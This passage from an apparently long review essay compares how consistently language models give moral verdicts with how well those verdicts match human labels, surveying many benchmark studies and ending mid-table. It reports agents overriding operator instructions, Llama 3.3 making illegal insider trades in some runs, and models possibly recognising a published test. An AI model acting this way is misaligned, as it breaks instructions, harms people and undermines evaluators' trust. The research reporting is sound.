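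The same table contains some evidence against the thesis's claim that consistency doesn't depend on capability. Across the nine models, SaGE on moral rules has a correlation of about 0.75 with HellaSwag accuracy, which is above the threshold, but only 0.24 with TruthfulQA accuracy. This is weak evidence at most, because the sample is as small and as mixed as before and HellaSwag accuracy is at best a measure of general ability.

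### The OPT models

One piece of evidence that consistency and accuracy are separate still holds despite these objections. The largest OPT model was much more accurate on HellaSwag than the smallest (0.712 compared with 0.313), but slightly less consistent on the same benchmark as measured by SaGE (0.146 compared with 0.164). Both models belong to the same family, so differences between developers cannot explain the result.

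The same five models showed the opposite pattern on TruthfulQA, where SaGE rose from 0.258 to 0.315 and accuracy ended slightly below where it began. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* had reported a similar result. Larger OPT models tended to be more consistent on TruthfulQA, but their truthfulness first fell with size and then returned to about the level of the smallest model. Researchers have compared consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA since at least 2022, when *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* tested OPT and GPT-3.

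The HellaSwag figures do not show that the larger models picked different endings more often. If a model picks the right ending 71.2% of the time and each run draws its wording at random, its choices must match in at least about 51% of pairs of runs (0.712²), because two right answers always match. A SaGE score of 0.146 is far below that, so SaGE must measure something other than how often the choices agree. It compares the meaning of texts, and the larger models may have varied more in how they expressed their answers while choosing more accurately. The result therefore shows that accuracy is separate from SaGE, but it may not show that accuracy is separate from how consistently a model gives the same fixed verdict across paraphrases.

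A model's consistency also varies with the kind of question. Falcon-7B had the highest SaGE score of the nine models on TruthfulQA, 0.577, but scored only 0.289 on HellaSwag, well below Mistral-7B and both Llama models. A correlation between consistency on one benchmark and accuracy on another would be even harder to interpret.

### Raising one without the other

Comparing existing models cannot show how deliberately making a model more consistent affects its accuracy. An experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) comes closer. A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight competing arguments about each of 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The same model then judged the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The researchers hoped that better arguments would lead to better judgments.

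Training made the model more consistent. On 680 ambiguous scenarios from a benchmark called MoralChoice, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on MORABLES, a set of 709 fables for which a model must pick the right moral from five (a loss of 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8). Two other versions of the training also made verdicts more consistent without improving moral judgment.

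The gain in consistency was also narrow, and a single consistency score would have hidden the differences between tests. When the model was given each side's account of the same conflict in turn, it sided with the narrator 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% afterwards. When it chose the better of two arguments, swapping their order changed its preference 38.5% of the time after training, up from 29.9%.

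This experiment is stronger evidence for the separation than the nine-model comparison, because the same model became more consistent on one test and less accurate on another. But it measured consistency under reordering, not paraphrasing, and tested consistency and accuracy on different questions. Each version of the training ran only once, on one small model. The experiment shows that training can raise one kind of consistency without raising accuracy, but not that this usually happens.

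In one experiment in Bonagiri's thesis, consistency and accuracy improved together. The second half of the thesis tests logical reasoning from premises that contradict facts a model has learned, such as that pigs are birds. Asking models first whether the premises were true narrowed the average gap in accuracy between familiar and contradictory premises from 27% to 11%, and overall accuracy rose by 7.5%. The thesis counts the narrower gap as a gain in consistency, but the gap is the difference between two accuracy scores, so this measure of consistency is partly tied to accuracy by definition.

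### Tests on moral benchmarks

The next step would be to measure paraphrase consistency and accuracy for many models on the same moral questions. No published study appears to have done this on ETHICS or a comparable benchmark of moral verdicts.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closest, but it studies a different kind of consistency. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned in four steps about 1,200 scenarios, 400 each from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101. Another model estimated how much each step drew on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) and virtue ethics (judging them by the character they express). The paper calls the reasoning stable if the same theory ranked highest in all four steps, which happened in only about one case in six.

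Stable reasoning led to the reference answer 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for reasoning that switched theory at every step. The difference varied from model to model.

| Model | Accuracy, stable reasoning | Accuracy, switching at every step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.6% | 66.9% | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6% | 52.8% | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.3% | 64.4% | −2.2 |

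These figures describe the relation within models, not between them, and they measure consistency within a single response. A model could switch theories at every step and still reach the same verdict under every paraphrase. The measure is also rather fragile. The scoring model divided 100 points among the five theories, and the leading theory typically averaged fewer than 30, so a small shift in points could count as a switch.

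The ETHICS part of the sample is also a weak test of accuracy. It has no commonsense morality questions, all of its utilitarianism items have the same correct label, and 88.3% of its virtue items share one label. A model could score well on those items by giving the same answer every time.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues gave six OpenAI models 100 scenarios and either let them draw on any ethical theory or told them to use just one. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy averaged 60.8% when the models could choose freely and 53.4% when they had to keep to one theory. Without step-by-step prompts, the restriction made almost no difference (53.8% with free choice and 54.0% with one theory). The restricted scores are averages over all five theories, including any that suited a scenario badly, so a well-chosen theory might have done better. Still, making a model stick to a principle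 can lower its accuracy, which the rule-of-thumb experiment with GPT-3.5 did not test.

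## The view that capable models gain in both

Capability could raise consistency and accuracy together even if neither score affects the other. A more capable model is better at recognising that two wordings pose the same question, so rewording should change its verdict less often. It has probably also learned more about which acts people condemn, so its verdicts should match theirs more often. The chance of giving the reference verdict, *p*, then moves towards 1 on most questions, and both scores rise. The argument fails on questions where a capable model usually disagrees with the reference verdict, because greater consistency there lowers accuracy.

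### Thirty-four models on general benchmarks

The largest test of this idea comes from outside ethics. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Riccardo Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. The benchmarks cover science, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and academic subjects. None is a moral benchmark, although MMLU includes some moral questions among its 57 subjects. The researchers took each model's most probable option as its answer, so random sampling could not change an answer. On average, models gave the same answer to all six wordings for roughly 70% to 85% of the questions.

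The correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among those with 16 to 150 billion. Across all the models, consistency plotted against accuracy forms a U, high for the least accurate models, lower in the middle and high again for the most accurate.

The left side of the U probably comes from models that ignore the question. Falcon-7B, EuroLLM-1.7B and two BLOOM models range from 0.56 to about 7 billion parameters, yet all four had the same accuracy on every benchmark (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%). If they all chose the same option number every time, their scores would match, because each score would be the share of questions with the correct answer in that position. Independent guessing would be very unlikely to produce such exact matches over thousands of questions. Rewording a question never changes the answer of a model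 that always picks the same option, so the model would be perfectly consistent even though its accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance.

The right side of the U supports the view that capable models gain in both accuracy and consistency, but the correlation of 0.79 probably overstates how closely the two scores rise together across models. Each point in the analysis is one model on one benchmark, so all the points come from a handful of large models, and an easy benchmark raises both scores. The large models answered 88% to 95% of questions correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 63% to 74% on RACE, a reading test where models were also least consistent. This difference between benchmarks would produce a positive correlation even if all the large models were equally good.

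Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, since two correct answers to the same question always match. A model of any size that is 95% accurate must give matching answers on at least 90% of pairs of wordings, but for a model that is 70% accurate, the guaranteed minimum is only 40%.

The change in sign between the two groups may reflect how accurate the models already were, rather than their size. Every model in the large group averaged at least 72% across the benchmarks, while the small group ranged from near-chance models to Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 79%. A small but accurate model may well behave like a large one. Parameter count would then matter only because the large group had no weak models.

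In a side experiment, Lunardi and colleagues asked models to reason step by step five times and took the majority answer. Among the models that could do this reliably, accuracy usually improved by less than 3%, while consistency across wordings fell by about 7%.

### Size and distance from human preferences

The best evidence that larger models come closer to people on moral questions is Takemoto's study of 75 model configurations on Moral Machine dilemmas. Most models judged 10,000 crash scenarios, and models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. The distance from people is the one described earlier, across nine factors such as age and species. If *mₖ* is the effect of factor *k* on the model's choices and *hₖ* is its effect on people's choices, the distance is

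*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²].

Distance from people fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.10. A model with ten times as many parameters was therefore about 21% closer to people. At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale.

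A model that chose at random would have zero for all nine effects, and its distance from people would be about 1.1, based on the human effects in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024). Takemoto's fitted line falls to that distance at around 10 billion parameters. A typical model smaller than this is further from people than a random one, so it must have definite preferences that people either don't share or hold much less strongly.

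Large models also differ from people, but often because they hold the same preferences more strongly. GPT-4's effects were above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing the larger group, compared with about 0.6 for people. It also had stronger preferences than people for sparing women, those crossing legally, and pedestrians over passengers. These five differences alone produce a distance of about 0.7, and GPT-4's total distance from people ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the version, so most of it came from stronger preferences rather than opposite ones.

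Takemoto also observes that "variance decreases at larger scales" and takes this as a sign of more reliable moral judgment. This variance is the spread in distance from people among different models of similar size. A smaller spread doesn't show that any one model would repeat its verdicts. The scenarios were all distinct, so the study did not measure consistency under resampling or paraphrase. A smaller spread also doesn't show that the models have similar preferences, because two models can be equally far from people in opposite directions. Takemoto acknowledges that larger models may be converging on a shared moral profile or becoming more consistent internally, and leaves the question open.

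Consistency does affect *D* indirectly. Answering at random in half of the scenarios halves all of a model's effects. Suppose a model's underlying preferences resemble people's but are stronger, like GPT-4's. As the model becomes more consistent, its effects grow from zero towards the human values and then past them, so *D* first falls and then rises. The size of *D* is therefore not evidence of how consistent a model is.

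Ahmad and Takemoto's earlier study covered 52 models and found a weaker trend. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54, compared with −0.73 in the later study. The median distance was 0.9 for both closed models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, and 1.2 for all open models.

The trend had several exceptions within model families. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was closer to people than the 3-billion version (a distance of 1.2 compared with 1.5). OpenAI's o1-mini, at 0.7, was closer than the full o1. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, was further from people (1.2) than Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest (0.9 to 1.0). Size therefore predicts distance fairly well on average but is a poor guide for choosing between two particular models.

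### Larger models and moral consistency

Few studies have directly tested whether larger models are more consistent when a moral question is reworded. One early study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), adapts the Moral Machine to 107 languages. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of the sentence introducing the brake failure, then tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in 14 languages. At least four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice in 75.9% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected agreement score similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56, indicating moderate agreement.

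Jin and colleagues report that the larger model was more consistent, but they give only combined figures for the two, so the size of the difference is unknown. The larger model was no closer to people in any meaningful sense. Its distance from human preferences was 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the smaller one. (These distances cover six factors instead of nine and use a different scale from Takemoto's.)

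Their other results allow a broader comparison. They measured how often each of 19 models makes the same choice when the order of the two options is swapped, and each model's distance from people. Five model families include models of different sizes.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Same choice after swapping options | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 → 70 billion | 96.3% → 97.2% | 0.83 → 0.91 |
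| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 billion | 94.1% → 95.8% | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 billion | 96.1% → 95.1% | 0.75 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 27 billion | 95.1% → 99.2% | 0.96 → 1.17 |
| Qwen 2 | 7 → 72 billion | 97.1% → 98.6% | 0.77 → 1.20 |

The larger model was more consistent in four of the five families. It was clearly closer to people only in Llama 3.1, where it was slightly less consistent, so no family showed a clear gain in both.

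Across all 19 models, the more consistent models tended to be further from people, with a correlation of about 0.61. GPT-3 was by far the least consistent, at 87.1%, but excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.71.

Much of this correlation probably arises because a model's distance from people grows when its answers are more uniform than theirs. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent model (99.5%) and the furthest from people (1.45). It chose to save humans over pets every time. Most people share that preference, so a score based on majority verdicts would count those choices as matches. The table is therefore evidence against the view that larger models match the spread of human opinion more closely, but it doesn't show that they side with the majority less often.

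The two research groups also disagree about the largest Gemma 2 model. Ahmad and Takemoto found it much closer to people than the two smaller ones, while Jin and colleagues found it further from people than the smaller ones. The studies used different numbers of factors and languages, and Jin and colleagues also supplied the start of each answer to prevent refusals. Either result could depend on such choices.

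More recently, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemma 4 model as judges of arguments. Each model judged 15,000 pairs in both orders, and crowdworkers' ratings determined which argument was better. The 4B model failed to pick the same winner in both orders in 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the 31B model. In pairs where a model picked the same winner both times, the 4B model agreed with the crowdworkers 78.5% of the time and the 31B model 80.4%. The researchers conclude that size mainly improves consistency.

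That conclusion depends on leaving out the pairs without a consistent winner, and there were far more of these for the smaller model. When a judge reverses its choice after a swap, exactly one of its two answers agrees with people. If we count these pairs as half right, agreement with people is about 69% for the smaller model and about 77% for the larger. On this count the larger model gained in both consistency and agreement, mostly because it was more consistent on pairs where it already tended to agree with people. But the task was to judge the quality of arguments, not to give moral verdicts.

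Models may also have become more consistent over time. According to the overview *Language Model Moral Competence*, a 2024 study of 20 models found that leading ones were consistent only 60% to 80% of the time across different formulations of a dilemma. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, published in 2026, five newer models gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. The studies used different dilemmas and different kinds of rewording, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the improvement. Large models can still be less consistent than their rivals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, gave identical verdicts on repeated runs for 86.6% of dilemmas, while another of their four models reached 96.1%.

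### Moral reasoning without a clear link to size

If general capability improved moral judgment, models that do well on mathematics or programming should also reason well about moral dilemmas. *MoReBench* (2025) found no sign that they do. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as identifying a particular person whom a decision would harm. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. A separate model checked which criteria each tested model's written reasoning met.

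The largest model did not have the best standard score in any of the five families compared. Medium-sized models did best in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and the smallest did best in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families. Scores also had little correlation (−0.245 to 0.216) with results on four general tests covering mathematics, programming, expert knowledge and user preference.

The length of the reasoning explains part of the result, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. Smaller models may also write out steps that larger ones carry out internally. *MoReBench*, a summary for the company Scale AI (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), therefore describes the larger models' reasoning as less visible, but not necessarily worse. When the benchmark adjusts scores for length, the largest model scores highest in every family except Gemini 2.5. However, the adjustment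 divides the score by the length of the reasoning, which biases it strongly toward short reasoning.

The low correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. They come from 14 models, all advanced reasoning models, so differences in ability were fairly small. For a correlation of 0.216 among 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so a substantial positive relation is still possible. More importantly, *MoReBench* measures neither accuracy nor consistency. Its dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, and a model can reason thoroughly and still reverse its verdict when a dilemma is reworded. The result is evidence that one kind of moral competence doesn't simply follow from general ability, but it doesn't show whether larger models match human verdicts more often.

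*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh et al., 2026) studied 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the lowest stages is based on punishment and self-interest, at the middle stages on social expectations and rules, and at the highest stages on abstract principles. The models responded to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse, and another model assigned a stage to each justification.

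Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Kasat and colleagues report this as significant, but a standard two-sided test for 13 models gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. When they grouped the models by size, the groups accounted for only 5% of the variation in stage. All 13 averages lay between 5 and 6, and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral (5.17) scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 (5.00). Because the scores were so close to the top of the scale, even a large difference in moral judgment might not show up.

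The models also scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues regard this as rigidity, since people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. This differs from paraphrase consistency, which requires the same answer only when the question is the same. A model could appeal to human dignity in every response and still give different answers about whether to steal the drug when the question is reworded. Some models chose actions that fitted a lower stage than their justifications, and the gap was widest in medium-sized models and narrowest in the largest reasoning models. This is modest evidence that the most capable models are more coherent, in the sense that their choices better match their reasons.

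### Size, later training or following instructions

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, avoid harmful answers and, in some cases, reason at length. Any of these steps could produce gains that look like effects of size.

Following instructions clearly matters for test scores. Lunardi and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral-Nemo with the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. The base version averaged 24% across the six benchmarks, and the instruction-tuned version averaged 63%. The prompt asked for a single digit from 1 to 4, and the base version's scores were almost identical to those of the models that seem to have always picked the same option. It probably could have answered many of the questions correctly but failed to do the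 task as asked. If so, learning to follow instructions made the model much more accurate but also less consistent, because it stopped giving the same answer to everything.

On moral dilemmas, training can matter as much as a very large difference in size. Ahmad and Takemoto measured a distance from people of 0.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1.6 for its successor, Llama 3.1, at the same size. On Takemoto's trend line, a model with twice the distance has about a thousandth as many parameters. The distance for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma also rose over two updates, from 1.1 to 2.0. The number of parameters cannot explain these increases, whatever the developers changed.

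Takemoto tried to separate the effect of size from other improvements by controlling for model family and release date. Larger models were still closer to people, and release date had no detectable effect. But 95% of the models came out within two years, and an average trend would hide updates that moved some models closer to people and others further away. The study also favoured models trained to follow instructions, because base models often respond unreliably to such prompts. It therefore can't show how much of the agreement with people comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

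Models trained to reason at length were closer to people than ordinary models of the same size, but this advantage shrank as models grew. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning models were about 30% closer at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no advantage at the top of the range. Small models can therefore make up some of the gap with larger ones without adding parameters. Kasat and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant overall difference among models with general, coding and reasoning training (*p* = 0.065), although their sample had few models of each type and almost no variation in stage.

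Consistency can also improve without changing the model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained 4B Gemma model four worked examples in its prompt. Even with randomly chosen examples, swapping the options changed its verdict on only 4.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. Examples picked for the purpose reduced this to 2.1%, but the model then labelled 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5 without examples.

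## The view that consistency is the better yardstick for moral questions

A weak link between consistency and accuracy counts against consistency only if accuracy is a good measure of moral judgment. Clausen and colleagues doubt that it is, because treating people's verdicts as correct confuses what people believe with what is right. A consistent model that often disagrees with the labels therefore may not be judging badly.

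### Doubts about the answer key

Their survey also gives more specific reasons to distrust the labels. ETHICS is supposed to test theories such as utilitarianism and deontology (judging acts by duties and rules), but crowdworkers wrote the scenarios for those parts, and Clausen and colleagues think these scenarios look more like tests of common sense, personal preference and etiquette. Eight of the 45 datasets state no theory of morality, and another nine lack even a minimal definition of the theory they use. Such weaknesses spread easily because 27 of the 45 belong to a group of datasets that borrow from one another.

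A more representative sample of people would not solve the problem, since it would only give a more precise measure of what people think. Clausen and colleagues accept that comparing models with people can be useful, but would call the result "agreement" instead of "accuracy".

They recommend consistency and certainty as measures of performance. Besides paraphrase consistency, they propose testing logical consistency, meaning whether a model follows a moral rule given in the prompt. For example, researchers can tell a model to put honesty above loyalty, ask it whether to lie for a friend, and check its answer against the rule without deciding whether the rule is right. In one study they cite, models were less likely to follow a rule that conflicted with Western values. Testing certainty means checking whether a model wavers on questions that divide moral theories or people. Measuring disagreement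 among people requires data from them, so this part of the proposal still depends on human judgments.

Clausen and colleagues also cite Bonagiri's finding that accuracy can't substitute for consistency. That finding is based on nine models and is weak, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because even if the two scores were perfectly correlated, the labels used to score accuracy would still record only what some people think.

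Consistency tests have some of the same weaknesses. The Moral Consistency Corpus is derived from Social-Chem-101, one of the three datasets the field relies on most. Dropping the labels removes the crowdworkers' verdicts, but the score still depends on the choice of questions.

### Reasonable disagreement

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the models' verdicts with a reference, 28 test consistency, and only ten assess whether a verdict is reasonable, whether or not it matches the reference.

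Their objection to reference verdicts comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions. To get a single reference verdict, researchers must combine conflicting judgments, and different methods give different results. The combined verdicts can contradict one another even when each person's own judgments are consistent. In this invented example, three annotators agree that a man was wrong to leave only if he had promised to stay and the promise still bound him.

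| Annotator | Did he promise? | Would a promise still bind him? | Did he do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority verdicts taken together are not, so no consistent model can be fully accurate when those verdicts are the answer key. A model that matched the majority on the first two questions and reasoned correctly from those answers would be marked wrong on the third.

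Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar situations alike and makes understandable mistakes. People can cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it, because they can predict how it will respond.

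Consistency is only one part of this standard. The other parts depend on human moral judgment, because somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. This standard is easier to defend than one that insists on a single right answer to every dilemma, but it is harder to score models against.

### Stable verdicts as a precondition

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) argue in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that consistency has to come before any choice of values. They call it a "floor" for alignment, because developers can't align a model with any set of values if its verdicts depend on details that are irrelevant to those values.

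They tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs, each with a decision that could reasonably go either way:

- **Chemical spill:** An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act at once.
- **Smart-home sale:** A support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down as too expensive.
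- **Data policy:** A customer asks a financial company's agent how it handles personal data. The agent can answer directly or follow its instructions and link to the policy.

Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, which varied details such as the size of a spill or the price of an upgrade. Every model answered each of the 25 combinations 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Another 1,000 runs per scenario added information that settled the dilemma, stating that everyone involved preferred the same option and that the agent had permission to choose it.

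To calculate stability, Libert and colleagues measure how often a model takes the action under each of five paraphrases, keeping the stakes fixed. They take the variance of the five rates, subtract the variance that random sampling alone would produce and divide by the largest variance possible. They average the result over the five levels of stakes, take the square root and subtract it from 1. If the rates were 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% at every level, stability would be about 0.60. It would be close to 0 if two paraphrases always led to the action and the other three never did.

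This differs from paraphrase consistency. A model that acts in half of its runs under every paraphrase has a stability of 1, yet any two of its runs agree only half the time. A separate score, decisiveness, is 0 for such a model and 1 for a model that always does the same thing at a given level of stakes. A third score, monotonicity, falls if a model switches back and forth as the stakes rise. The last, Pareto viability, measures how often the model chooses the right option in the settled cases, with chance performance set to 0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

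The table gives the overall scores. Its last column is the largest gap, in percentage points, between two paraphrases with the same stakes.

| Model | Chemical spill | Data policy | Smart-home sale | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
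| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 points at least once in the test. Models that did well in one scenario sometimes did poorly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the data policy.

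The scores don't depend on which values a model has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.80, although Claude almost always answered the customer's question about data and Kimi followed the instruction to hold back in 85% to 90% of runs.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that anyone can align. Three scripted scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and one of their own results counts against it. In the data policy scenario, GPT-5.4 gave unstable verdicts while the dilemma had two defensible answers, but it had a perfect score once extra information left only one.

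### Consistent and wrong

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem in the same scenario. It sometimes insisted on giving the customer details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It chose the right option in only about 72% of the settled cases. Given its overall score of 0.81, its other three scores, which don't use a right answer, must all have been close to 1.

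Philosophers have long raised this problem against coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* discusses two such objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it gives no obvious reason to think that they match reality. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it, much as Claude and Kimi earned nearly the same score with opposite policies.

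One common reply is that coherence can add to credibility but can't create it, as when witnesses in court tell the same story. Agreement helps only if the witnesses already tend to be right. Suppose two independent witnesses give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. If each witness is right 60% of the time, the chance that they are both right rises to 69%. If each is right 50% of the time, their agreement adds nothing, and if each is right only 40% of the time, it lowers the chance to 31%. Repeated answers from one model are weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because they come from the same training and therefore share the same mistakes.

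Even when witnesses are independent and fairly reliable, and other things are equal, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, proved this for every standard probabilistic measure of coherence. Agreement can still be good evidence in a particular case.

In ethics, the same dispute arises over reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Richard Brandt objected that people's confidence in their starting judgments is no reason to believe those judgments. The result could be "coherent fiction", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could start with the considered judgment that random killing is morally required.

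Defenders reply that the method is valuable because it requires people to reflect, which includes seriously considering rival principles and the arguments for and against them. They accept that a person can complete the process and still hold unjustified views. This defence gives little support to a consistency score, because a model can give the same verdict on five paraphrases without considering any argument.

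The training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows how this can happen in a language model. Training made the model's verdicts steadier under reordering but lowered its accuracy on fables. It also made the model's advice more direct, reducing the share of hedged or indirect replies to everyday advice posts from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model accepted the user's framing of the problem more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. Giving the untrained model four chosen examples made it even steadier than training did, and it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. The researchers suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict adopts the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. They warn that consistency checks would hide this problem.

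### A necessary condition

Libert and colleagues can accept all of this, because they offer consistency as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. The limits derived earlier partly support them, because a very inconsistent model cannot have high accuracy on single answers when every question has one right answer. These limits can be applied without an answer key, which is useful when models are more capable than the people who oversee them.

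However, a necessary condition can't be used to rank the models that meet it. If two models both give consistent answers about 95% of the time, a small difference in consistency doesn't suggest that one has better moral judgment. Clausen and colleagues recommend consistency and certainty as indicators of how well a model performs, which requires more than a necessary condition. Their criticism of accuracy may be right, but it doesn't show that consistency can replace it.

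The condition also can't be so strict that it excludes every inconsistent judge, because that would exclude human experts too. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and framing of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise in the topic didn't reduce the effect.

Libert and colleagues also advise against training models to score well on their test. The easiest way for a model to raise most of its scores may be to hold one firm preference, so training could produce rigid rule-following instead of good judgment.

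### When a changed verdict is right

A model should sometimes change its verdict when a scenario is reworded, because the new wording can change the moral question. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether three fairly small models could apply a single ethical theory consistently. They wrote three versions of each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst case. They call the versions morally equivalent, but they also say that the questions reflect "slightly different moral tensions". Where the tension differs, a different answer may be correct, so some of the contradictions may not be errors.

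Deciding whether two wordings pose the same question can itself require a moral theory. "She let him die" and "she killed him" describe the same outcome, which may be all that matters to a utilitarian, but many deontologists see an important difference. Wording can also be evidence, since someone who writes "my so-called friend" reveals something about the conflict that "my friend" leaves out. Retelling a dilemma from another person's point of view raises similar doubts. So even though a consistency test needs no answer key, its designers still have to judge which differences matter.

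Some changes are much harder to justify morally. In a separate test, Libert and colleagues gave models an opportunity for insider trading and varied details such as the company's name. Llama 3.3 70B never made the illegal trade under some company names but made it in 88.7% of runs under others. Three other models never made the trade in 27,000 reworded runs, but they may have recognised the test because it had been published.

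A good test must also check that verdicts change when they should. A model that always took the same action would get full marks for stability, decisiveness and monotonicity on the test by Libert and colleagues. It would still score zero overall, because it would be right in only half of the settled cases, which is no better than chance. The test can detect such a model only because it includes cases with a known right answer.

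## Whether more consistent models agree more with people

On everyday dilemmas, more consistent models tend to agree more with people, but the evidence is limited and one model is a major exception. (In the Moral Machine comparison of 19 models, the more consistent ones were further from human preferences.) Sachdeva and van Nuenen had seven models judge 10,826 AITA posts. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged them twice because of the cost. All ran at their default settings, with a low but non-zero temperature.

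### Seven models on Reddit dilemmas

The two middle columns are Krippendorff's alphas. The last two show how often each model blamed only the other party ("not the asshole") or only the poster ("you're the asshole"). The forum's own rulings were "not the asshole" in 76.4% of cases and "you're the asshole" in 17%.

| Model | Resampling consistency | Agreement with Redditors | Blames other party only | Blames poster only |
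|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 0.17 | 86.9% | 8.3% |
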